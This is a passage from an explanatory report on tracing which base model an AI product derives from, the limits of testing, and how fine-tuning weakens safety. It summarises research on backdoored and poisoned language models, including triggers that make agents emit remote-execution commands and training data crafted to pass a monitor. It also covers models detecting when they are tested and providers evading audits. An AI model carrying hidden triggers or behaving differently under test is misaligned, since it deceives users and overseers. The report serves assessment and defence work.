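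Suppose the clinic's assessor suspects that the medical assistant descends from a particular open-weight model. The assessor sends 1,000 prompts to the assistant, the candidate base and three controls. The assistant agrees with the candidate on 400 prompts (40%) and with the controls on 350, 330 and 310. The standard formula for comparing two agreement rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured on T prompts, is z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/T), where p is the average of the two rates. Comparing the candidate with the closest control gives p = 0.375 and z = 0.05 / 0.0217, or about 2.31. The p-value, which is the probability of getting a z at least this high by chance if the two true rates were equal, is about 1%.

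Making several comparisons raises the probability that at least one result is misleading by chance, so Nikolić and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons, the next with 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on.

| Control | Agreement with the assistant | z | p-value | Must not exceed |
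|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 31% | 4.21 | 0.00001 | 0.017 |
| B | 33% | 3.25 | 0.0006 | 0.025 |
| A | 35% | 2.31 | 0.010 | 0.05 |

All three p-values are low enough, so the assessor concludes that the assistant descends from the candidate. With only 400 prompts and the same percentages, the comparison with control A would give z = 1.46 and a p-value of 0.07, and the test would be inconclusive.

The choice of controls can matter just as much. If the assessor unknowingly included among the controls a sibling of the assistant that agreed with it on 39% of the 1,000 prompts, the p-value for that comparison would be about 0.32, and the assessor would miss that the assistant descends from the candidate. The assessor could also wrongly infer descent if the assistant and the candidate were both medical models and the controls were all general-purpose, because high agreement might reflect only the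 shared subject.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections of models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the descents it reported were real (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real descents (recall). In the more varied collection, precision fell below 10% when they used only four randomly chosen controls, although an assessor who picked controls deliberately should do better. More prompts increased recall but slightly reduced precision, because the test began to pick up faint similarities between unrelated models.

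### Fingerprints from answers, tokens and weights

A fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights or outputs that helps to show which model it was derived from. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for fingerprints in a model's mistakes. The name comes from the study of old manuscripts, in which scholars infer how texts are related from the variants they share. Zhang and colleagues select 40 of 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The candidate base model must answer each one incorrectly but confidently, and give the same answer when the options are rearranged. They also choose questions to which an unrelated model tends to give a different answer. They then ask the suspect model these questions with the options in every rotated order, and measure how often it makes the candidate's mistakes.

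Stemma identified 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that misclassified 1% of unrelated pairs as related. On the same benchmark, the agreement test of Nikolić and colleagues identified 19.4%. Most of this gap seems to come from prompt format. Base models received plain text while chat models received text marked up as a conversation, and this difference changes the first word of an answer more than the choice between four options. When every model received plain text, the agreement test ranked pairs slightly better than Stemma overall, but Stemma still identified more related pairs at the 1% threshold (89.8%, against 81.6% for the best alternative).

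With a 1% error rate, an assessor who compares one model with 100 unrelated candidates should expect about one false match. Zhang and colleagues advise against using a Stemma score as the only basis for an accusation.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, compare the words that models consider, including those they do not choose. They give each model 250 unfinished sentences, such as one about the capital of a country, and record the 20 most likely next tokens shortly before the end of the model's internal computation. For one sentence, let A be the set of tokens from the first model and B the set from the second. The Jaccard similarity is

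J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If two sets of 20 have eight tokens in common, together they contain 32 different tokens, and the similarity is 8/32 = 0.25. The fingerprint score is the average over all 250 sentences.

TokenPrint scores averaged 0.22 for pairs of models with no documented relationship and 0.39 for fine-tuned models paired with their bases. Pairs from the Pythia family, which learned from identical data but share no weights, averaged 0.48, so common training data alone can produce a high score. This limits TokenPrint as evidence that one model descends from another, but it could help an assessor determine whether two models learned from similar text. The fine-tuned and Pythia averages come from only three pairs each, though Wu and colleagues found the same effect in models from other organisations.

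The fingerprint was also tested on five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The documented base was always among the two closest matches out of 33 candidates but came first only once, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In that case the fingerprint correctly identified the mathematics version of Qwen, whereas someone going by the model's size and vocabulary would have chosen the general-purpose version.

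Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid behaviour altogether and compare weights. A typical language model consists of a stack of blocks. Each block contains one matrix that takes in the model's working state and another that writes a correction back to it. Multiplying the two gives a square matrix M with d rows. Training tends to give M a large component along the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) even in unrelated models, so Thakur and Khoury subtract it:

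R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I,

where I is the identity matrix and tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The remainder R is specific to a particular training history. They match up the blocks of the two models, calculate the cosine similarity between each pair of remainders and average the results. Identical models score 1 and unrelated models score close to 0.

In experiments on small models, quantized copies scored 0.999 on average, fine-tuned copies 0.98, and copies with 30–70% of their weights deleted 0.94. Distilled students scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models, even though distillation had made their outputs more like the teacher's. The score therefore shows whether a model was built from another's weights or only trained to imitate its outputs, which the output-based methods struggle to do. A model that inherits only part of its weights from another, as in a merge, scores correspondingly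 lower.

Results on public models were similar. Two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 scored above 0.99 against it, and seven independent models with the same structure scored below 0.001. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further on code, scored 0.336. This is still far above the independent models' scores, but it suggests that heavy further training like Cursor's can weaken the signal considerably.

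The formal evidence is weaker than the scores make it appear. When a suspect model scores higher than all n unrelated models in the comparison, Thakur and Khoury's method guarantees only that the p-value is at most 1/(n + 1). With seven unrelated models, that bound is 0.125. An assessor would need 19 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, but few model designs have that many independent models with the same dimensions.

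Most of these methods look for a single closest match, which suits a fine-tuned model better than a merge with several parents. Qiu and colleagues instead produce a set of likely ancestors. They measure the suspect's distance from every candidate and test whether the closest one is closer than chance would explain. The test shuffles the distances among the candidates separately for each prompt and checks how often the shuffled data contain an equally extreme candidate. If this is rare, they add the closest candidate to the set and repeat the test on the rest, until no remaining candidate is closer than chance would explain.

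Given enough prompts, the set should contain every true ancestor on the list with at least the chosen probability, usually 95%. When 50 candidates included two true ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases. The average set contained 2.1 models, so few unrelated models were included.

| Method | Access the assessor needs | Models in the main tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with controls | Outputs of all models | Over 600, with up to 4 billion weights | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
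| Stemma | Token probabilities of the candidate, text from the suspect | 56, with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled ones | Identified 87.8% of related pairs, with 1% false positives |
| TokenPrint | Internal states of both models; a weaker version needs the top five output tokens | 32, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights | True base in the top two for 5 of 5 models; 4-bit copies scored 0.82–0.85 against the originals |
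| Centered residual signatures | Weights of both models, which must have the same depth and width | 45 pairs of small models, plus ten public models compared with Llama 2 | Separated all related pairs from unrelated ones |
| Provenance sets | Outputs of all models | 455, with up to 3 billion weights | Found both ancestors among 50 candidates in 96% of cases |

The results in the table are not directly comparable, because each team chose its own models and measured success differently. If an assessor has both sets of weights and the models have the same dimensions, comparing them with residual signatures seems the best starting point. If the assessor can use a product only through an interface, Stemma has the strongest results under realistic conditions, though so far these come only from its developers.

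### What the tests can miss

An assessor can find a base only if it is on the list of candidates, and a company's unreleased model will not be. To test what happens when the base is missing, Wu and colleagues removed the true base of each of the five distilled models from the list. In every case the new closest match was another model from the same developer, which an assessor could easily have mistaken for the true base. When they also removed the base's close relatives, the top candidates were nearly tied in four of the five cases. A near tie may therefore indicate that the true base is missing, but they have not yet established how small the gap has to be. The 95% guarantee of Qiu and colleagues also covers only ancestors on the list.

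Distilled models are a particular problem for output-based tests. Zhang and colleagues count a distilled student as related to its source, so an assessor cannot tell from a positive Stemma result whether the suspect inherited weights or only imitated answers. This matters for safety because a model that started from the base's weights may still have a flaw in them, whereas a student learns only what shows in the teacher's outputs, although that can include unwanted traits. An assessor with both sets of weights could compare them directly, but without them it may be impossible to tell inheritance from distillation.

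The tests also largely depend on nobody trying to defeat them. Nikolić et al. and Zhang et al. both exclude developers who deliberately alter a model to hide its origin. Thakur and Khoury's score is unaffected by some ways of rearranging a model's weights, but they do not claim it withstands every attempt at disguise. A provider that recognised an auditor's questions could answer them with the model it claims to use and give everyone else a cheaper one. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence when the developer would benefit from hiding the base model.

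It is unclear whether any of these methods would have identified Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2. Cursor has not released Composer 2's weights, which rules out residual signatures. The output-based methods might have worked, but their developers tested them on models with at most 32 billion weights, compared with about a trillion in Kimi K2.5. Cursor's unusually extensive further training and the instructions its editor adds to every request might also have made the base model harder to identify.

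An assessor who identifies the base model has a name to look up, but still does not know the model's training data or flaws. Customers who learned that Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5 did not learn what Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on. Cursor describes the training text it added only as a "large code-dominated data mix". For Composer 2.5, it used 25 times as many synthetic programming tasks as before but has not disclosed which model generated them.

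## Why testing cannot fully replace missing information

An assessor who cannot find out how developers made a model can still test the result. The vendor of the clinic's assistant has the weights, so it can ask as many questions as it can afford and pay a pharmacist to mark the answers. If enough questions would bring out every serious flaw, the gaps in the model's history would hardly matter. The case against relying on tests alone has three premises:

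1. A comprehensive assessment must find each serious failure that could occur in the intended use, or else put a limit on how likely it is.
2. Tests reveal a failure that depends on a rare condition only if they include that condition.
3. Without the model's history, the assessor often cannot tell which conditions to include.

If all three hold, testing alone can leave serious failures that the assessor has neither found nor limited. For some products, though, testing may well be enough.

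### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and the assessor draws n test questions at random from that same use. If the tests are independent, the probability that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

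because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At the clinic, where staff ask 50,000 questions about doses in a year, a rate that high would mean 50 wrong answers. An error that affects one answer in 10,000, like the wrong doses in the earlier example, has about a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the 3,000 tests. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure, each marked by someone who would notice a wrong dose.

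Even these modest bounds hold only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Thirty questions, each reworded a hundred times, provide less evidence than 3,000 separate questions. If the assessor writes in full sentences while the nurses write in abbreviations, the bound does not cover the nurses' questions, however many the assessor tests. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of April 2026* (2026) notes that measuring a model's propensities works only if the model cannot detect that it is being tested.

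The vendor's best test is probably a trial at the clinic that samples the questions staff ask, since this is closer to real use. But the sample will contain only questions asked during the trial, and the bound holds only if future questions arrive in the same proportions. An attacker who knows a phrase that makes the assistant misbehave can send it at any time, so its rarity in the trial offers no protection.

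### The standard that other products meet

No product assessment reveals every serious failure. Regulators approve medicines after trials with perhaps a few thousand patients. By the same formula, a trial of 3,000 people cannot rule out a side effect that affects one patient in 2,000, so regulators keep watching for rarer effects once the medicine is on sale. It seems unfair to hold a chatbot to a stricter standard than a medicine.

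This objection defeats any demand for certainty, but the premise requires only a limit on the likelihood of failure. Drug trials supply such a limit because their patients roughly resemble later patients, and because a drug has no hidden trigger that changes its effect. Gipiškis and colleagues also point out that safety engineers rely on experienced specialists who can relate a new product to past incidents. In mature fields, engineers may be able to look up an acceptable level of risk in a technical standard. They cannot do this for the most advanced general-purpose AI, and a specialist cannot relate a model to past incidents without some idea of where it came from.

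Sometimes a product's design limits the harm it can cause. If a model can only sort incoming letters into five folders, the worst outcome is a letter in the wrong folder, whatever went into its training. A clinic might reasonably accept such a product based on a few hundred tests. The design of the assistant that drafts free text about medicines sets no such limit. The objection justifies accepting some risk from that assistant, but it does not establish how much risk the clinic is accepting.

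### Failures that depend on a rare condition

Some failures happen only when an input meets a particular condition. Their overall rate is r × q, where r is the share of inputs that meet the condition and q is the probability of failure on those inputs. Suppose a certain abbreviation appears in one question in 10,000 and the assistant misreads it every time. An assessor who samples questions at random needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the error, but someone who already suspects the abbreviation needs only one. Tests that never include the abbreviation provide no evidence about q, however many there are.

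Backdoors are the extreme case, because someone has chosen the triggering condition so that it will not come up by accident. In a 2024 study, researchers at Anthropic built models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared, and several kinds of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this result as a reason to look for new defences.

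Poisoned data is training material that someone has altered to change a model's behaviour. To find out how little of it is needed, Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor, but slowly.

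The number of poisoned examples needed may not be nearly constant for every kind of poison. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post, describes a poison that makes a model favour some subject. Its effect depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. An assessor therefore has no general threshold below which poisoned data is harmless.

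A backdoor can do much more harm than producing gibberish if the model acts on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the text that their models first learned from. They then trained the models further on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would, to turn them into agents that type commands. The backdoor survived this training. For 92.7% of test requests with the trigger present, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, produced at least once in 32 attempts a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine. The rate for a single attempt is lower, but an attacker may get many attempts.

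Hu and colleagues conclude that a capability evaluation on clean inputs "gives no hint" of the backdoor. On a standard set of clean requests, the poisoned models produced the command in 0.0% of samples. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, compared with 58.3% for a model without the poison. The trigger was ordinary text, a file path containing a certain company's name. A second trigger, a rare string of symbols, worked for only 10.5% of requests.

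An assessor can sometimes set off a backdoor without the exact trigger. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often worked, and in some models a single fragment was enough. But in experiments by Souly and colleagues, the models mostly behaved normally when given a similar-looking phrase. How close a test has to come probably depends on how the attacker trained the model, which the assessor does not know.

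All of this evidence comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves, most of them far smaller than leading commercial models. It shows that backdoors can survive clean training and escape ordinary tests, but not how many models in circulation contain one. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack worked more often on larger models, succeeding on 13.1% of requests at 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion, so the small size of the tested models gives little reason to expect larger ones to be safer.

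### How history suggests what to test

A model can have conditional failures that nobody planted. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports one that few assessors would have thought to look for. CrowdStrike, an American company that sells computer security products and services, has a commercial interest in such findings, but it describes its method in some detail.

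The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, 50 programming tasks. They varied the instructions by adding details that had no bearing on the code, such as the type and location of the organisation the model was working for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, making 30,250 requests. A second model judged whether the code was secure. A person also marked 85 of the answers, and measured against those marks, the second model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

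With no added details in the instructions, 19% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers and is one of 121 results, so chance may have exaggerated it. The broader pattern is harder to attribute to chance, because the terms with a clear effect were ones the Chinese government considers sensitive.

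CrowdStrike does not know the cause, but it thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It raises the possibility that training meant to make the model follow official political values also taught it negative associations with certain words, which then affected unrelated work. If so, DeepSeek may not have expected the effect.

The researchers say that these political biases were "to some extent" easy to anticipate. That is true for someone who knew that the model came from a Chinese company and what Chinese law requires of AI services. An assessor who did not know the model's origin would have had no particular reason to mention Tibet in a programming test. Composer 2's customers were in this position before anyone identified its base model as Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, although nobody has reported that Kimi K2.5 has the same flaw.

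Knowing which model's weights a model was built from may not be enough to show an assessor what to test. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and it often showed even stronger biases than R1. An assessor who compared weights would trace it to Llama, an American model, and might never think to test Chinese political topics, because the relevant influence came from R1's answers.

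The vendor of the clinic's assistant could use its model's history similarly. If the vendor knew that the medical fine-tuning data came from one country, it could test the model on drugs that have different names elsewhere. If it knew that the conversational data came from a forum where people traded home remedies, it would ask the model about those remedies. Without this information, the vendor can still guess what to test, and a good pharmacist will guess well about medicine, but medical expertise would not lead anyone to test a file path or the name of a banned religious movement.

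### What makers know about their own data

A model's maker may not understand the training data either. In a collection of hundreds of millions of documents, 250 bad ones are easy to miss, and recent work suggests that even careful screening has limits.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which researchers asked Claude to write training examples that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims or behave in ways its developers did not want. The examples also had to pass an automatic monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude succeeded, given enough attempts and the monitor to practise against, which shows that data can look harmless to an automatic screen and still teach a model harmful behaviour. The researchers call the test deliberately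 one-sided, and an outside attacker would not normally be able to practise against the monitor. The monitor is also only one of several defences, and the resulting models were never deployed.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) shows a different difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written after being told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the user gave a particular name, and never otherwise. Adding clean data turned seemingly inert data into a backdoor, although one would expect it to dilute the effect.

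The effect also extended to harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples of an assistant exploiting the way its work is graded, together with an instruction asking it to do so. A model fine-tuned only on those examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When clean examples made up four fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7%, while the rate under a normal instruction stayed about where it had been before fine-tuning. The experiment used small models and purpose-built datasets, but anyone who had checked the suspicious examples by training a model on them alone would have judged them safe.

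These results show that an assessor could not certify a model as safe from a list of datasets, or even from the datasets themselves. The objection is correct to that extent, and disclosure offers less than its advocates sometimes imply. But the maker's knowledge is still useful. A maker who cannot predict what a dataset will do can search it for test questions and say which countries and languages it came from. When a failure turns up, the maker can train a small model without the suspect data to see whether the failure goes away.

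Clarke and colleagues found that the effect of one set of examples depended on what other data it was mixed with. This arguably makes a full history more useful, since a developer who knows about only one part of the data cannot check the combination. However, they used the poisoned and clean examples in a single fine-tuning run, which differs somewhat from a supply chain, where one developer trains a model and another continues later with different data.

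### When a model has already seen the test

Missing information about training data can also make an assessor's test results hard to interpret. Researchers call it contamination when a model has trained on a benchmark's questions, as the clinic's model may have done with a licensing exam.

Let c be the share of questions the model has seen, m its accuracy on those, and t its accuracy on questions it has not seen. Its score is then

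s = c × m + (1 − c) × t.

The assessor needs to know how accurately the assistant will answer new questions from the clinic's staff, but observes only its test score. Suppose, as an invented example, that the assistant scores 70% on a medical exam and correctly answers 95% of any questions it has memorised. If it had seen none of the exam in training, its accuracy on new questions is also 70%. If it had seen half, that accuracy is (0.70 − 0.5 × 0.95)/0.5, or 45%. An assessor can seldom do this calculation with real numbers, because none of the 13 companies in the transparency index discloses how much the test questions overlap with the training data.

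A developer may have trained a model to refuse the exact requests in a public safety test of dangerous questions, either deliberately or because the test was in a dataset the developer downloaded. The model will then refuse nearly all of them, but the result will be a poor predictor of how it responds when someone rewords a request.

Of all the gaps in a model's history, unknown overlap between its training data and the tests is probably the one that further testing can best make up for, because the assessor can write new questions and keep them private. Writing them takes experts' time, however, and the results cannot be compared with the published scores of other models. The vendor also still cannot reuse the upstream developer's own results, as it would have liked. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that test data can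 reinforce the biases in a training set. For example, if the new medical questions come from the same few textbooks as the training data, they may omit the same groups of patients.

### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

An assessor who has tested for tampering and found nothing will want to know how much that is worth. The answer depends on the chance that the test would have detected tampering had there been any. Let π be the probability of tampering before the test and d the chance of detection, and suppose the test never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of tampering after a clean result is

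P(tampered | clean) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)].

The following figures are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of models has been tampered with. They start from a probability of 1%.

| Chance that the test detects tampering | Probability of tampering after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

With a 20% chance of detection, the probability falls only from 1% to 0.008/0.998, or about 0.8%. An evaluation on clean inputs like the one Hu and colleagues ran belongs in the top row, because the poisoned and unpoisoned models looked the same.

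Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if they miss different things. If ten independent tests, each with a 20% chance of detecting a backdoor, all found nothing, the probability that a backdoor exists would fall to about 0.1%. But when all ten consist of ordinary questions about medicines, if one misses a backdoor, the others probably will too, and the probability stays near 0.8%.

A larger difficulty is that the assessor usually doesn't know d, the test's chance of detecting tampering. A test that reliably finds one kind of tampering may be useless against another, so d depends on what kind of tampering may have occurred, which is part of the missing history. That history also affects the starting probability that the model was tampered with. Tampering is less likely in a file that came directly from a well-known laboratory than in one that passed through three unknown parties, but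 the assessor can use this only if they know which kind of file they have.

### Reading the weights instead of the history

The vendor has the weights, which contain every lasting effect of training. In principle, someone who could interpret the weights well enough would not need the training history or the right test questions. This is the most promising way around the argument because it would find a rare condition without anyone having to guess it.

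Testing can already detect some backdoors. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from an open-weight model without knowing the trigger or what it does. The scanner relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the examples used to poison them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

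With a detection rate of 36 in 41 (about 88%) and a starting probability of 1%, Bayes' rule gives a probability of tampering of about 0.12% after a clean scan, far lower than ordinary questions achieve. That holds only if the tampering resembles the kind in the trial. The scanner works less well when the trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code, and it may miss other types of backdoor. The trial also included only thirteen clean models, so the exact version of the formula for clean tests still allows a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

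Other results are a reason for caution. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's unprompted output would reveal a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this with models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Certain features separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. But switching those features off often failed to stop the change of language, so a feature that detects a trigger need not control the behaviour. The researchers also knew the triggers in advance. An assessor who doesn't know the trigger would still have to include it in a prompt before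 the feature could respond to it.

Inspecting weights can replace some of the missing history, mainly by finding fixed backdoor triggers in models that an assessor can download. It offers no guarantee, and Microsoft advises against treating its own scanner as "a silver bullet". The scanner reconstructs planted triggers, so it would miss an unplanted flaw such as misreading a rare abbreviation. Weights also do not show whether the developer hid a failed safety test or which languages the model's refusals were tested in. Methods for reading weights may improve quickly, which would weaken this part of the argument.

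### The dispute over what auditors need to see

Similar arguments have come up in the debate about how much access outside auditors should have. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code. It gave the example of auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote the claim and call it unsubstantiated.

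"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" (2024) argues that black-box testing is unreliable for finding rare failures such as backdoors, because auditors can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs. The paper calls for auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access allows stronger attacks and the study of a model's internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, methods, documentation and the developer's own test results, which help auditors aim their tests and trace a problem back to the decision that caused it.

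*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box access. A black-box audit yields concrete evidence about the actual system, works the same way for any kind of model, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper also claims that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That seems too strong, since it is true only of the inputs the auditor tried and only while the provider serves the same version. But the two papers disagree less than they appear to, because this one calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more.

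Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to answer that question in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They treat access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately. All three can be limited. For example, two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. With more access, evaluators should overlook fewer dangerous capabilities, but providing it takes up the developer's staff time and could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these problems with precautions that other industries already use.

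One proposal has three levels of access and information. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Partial access to the internals, with substantial information, might suit a large improvement in capability. Full access to the internals, with comprehensive information, would be for the biggest advances or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result.

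The clinic's vendor has full access to the weights and as much time as it can pay for, but hardly any information, so it does not fit any of these levels. It also cannot easily argue that its model is a minor update for which black-box tests are enough, because it would have to know which model the merge started from and how much the later developers had changed.

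## Why an upstream model's safety results may not hold after modification

The laboratory that trained the clinic's original model probably published some safety results, and the vendor would save a lot of work by relying on them. Doing so assumes that if the upstream model was safe, a model derived from it is safe enough. The assumption can fail in four ways:

1. The derived model inherits a flaw that the upstream tests missed.
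2. It loses a safeguard, such as the tendency to refuse dangerous requests.
3. It gains a capability that the upstream model did not have when the laboratory tested it.
4. Parts that work well separately produce a new failure in combination.

Upstream safety results vary in how well they apply to a modified model. A flaw that the laboratory reported is probably still present after modification, so the report remains good evidence of it. A high refusal rate may no longer hold after one round of fine-tuning. The laboratory could not have tested for a failure that arises only when a vendor connects the model to its own search function.

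### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning searches for weights θ that maximise

Σ log p(y | x; θ),

where the sum covers all the training examples and p(y | x; θ) is the probability that the model gives the desired answer y to the prompt x. If none of the examples contains a dangerous request, the sum is the same whether or not the model would still refuse one. Nothing in the procedure protects the refusals, and changes that improve medical answers may disturb them.

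Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning models on ordinary, harmless instructions made them more likely to help with harmful requests. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several later explanations. For example, safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or only a small share of the weights, which would make its effects easy to undo.

More recent work measures how much safety a model loses and under what conditions. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five subjects and measured their average refusal rate on seven sets of harmful requests. The table gives the refusal rate before fine-tuning and the change afterwards in percentage points.

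| Model | Before | Mathematics | Programming | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The refusal rate fell in 15 of the 16 cases, but by very different amounts. After training on programming, Llama 3.2 3B refused only 13.6% of the harmful requests, while Qwen3 4B refused almost as many as before. An assessor therefore cannot predict how much the refusal rate will fall from the subject of the training data alone. The result also depends on the test used. The medical version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests in one set and 22.1% in another.

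According to Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Safety Offset Learning*, the effect of training on safety depends on whether it teaches a model to answer where it used to refuse. Ordinary harmless data had fairly modest effects in their experiments. This would explain the small changes after training on mathematics, since models rarely refuse mathematics problems. But models rarely refuse programming tasks either, and both Llama models lost many refusals after training on those.

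Seth and colleagues ran each case only once. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study by Canada's National Research Council for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the tests, because a single run may not give a reliable estimate.

In a separate experiment, the one most relevant to the clinic's vendor, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between doctors and patients. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, so the share of requests it did not refuse more than tripled. The model began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. It may not have learned any chemistry from the consultations, and the researchers warn against reading lost refusals as new hazardous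 knowledge. Fine-tuning weakened a safeguard, and what the model could then reveal depended on the information already in the upstream model.

Medical fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts, using 270 harmful instructions for a simulated hospital robot that the models controlled. Seven of the medical models were safer, and the average difference was small enough to be due to chance. However, some of the base models may have had little safety to lose. Many of the medical models were based on Llama, and the Llama models in the study broke at least one principle of medical ethics in about 81% of their responses on average.

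Other medical comparisons found a decline in safety. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical ethics through conversations in Japanese, a medical version of Qwen3-8B scored 4.50 for safety, compared with 5.60 for the original. The gap was wider at 32 billion weights, with scores of 4.85 and 6.40, so using a larger model did not prevent the decline.

Modification may also affect safety behaviours other than refusal. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) tested whether a model would abandon a correct judgment when a patient contradicted the evidence, for instance by denying that they drank alcohol despite blood tests that pointed to it. Qwen3-8B reversed 27% of its correct judgments, and a medically fine-tuned version reversed 50%. The fine-tuned model also gave different judgments in 13 of 40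 pairs of patients who differed only in details such as gender or age, compared with 6 of 40 for Qwen3-8B. With so few cases, either difference could be chance. If the differences are real, fine-tuning worsened two flaws that the upstream model already had.

A general safety test can miss such a change. Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But on requests for unfair lending, the share of answers that used attributes such as sex or religion as a justification rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. A bank that relied on the general refusal rate would have missed both this problem in the original model and its increase after fine-tuning.

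Fine-tuning can also add capabilities, which is usually its purpose. Cursor's further training made Composer 2 better at programming than Kimi K2.5, so even if Kimi K2.5 failed a test of breaking into a computer network, Composer 2 might pass it.

### Merging

Suppose two developers fine-tune the same base model W₀, producing W₀ + Δ₁ and W₀ + Δ₂. Their weighted average is

W₀ + aΔ₁ + (1 − a)Δ₂.

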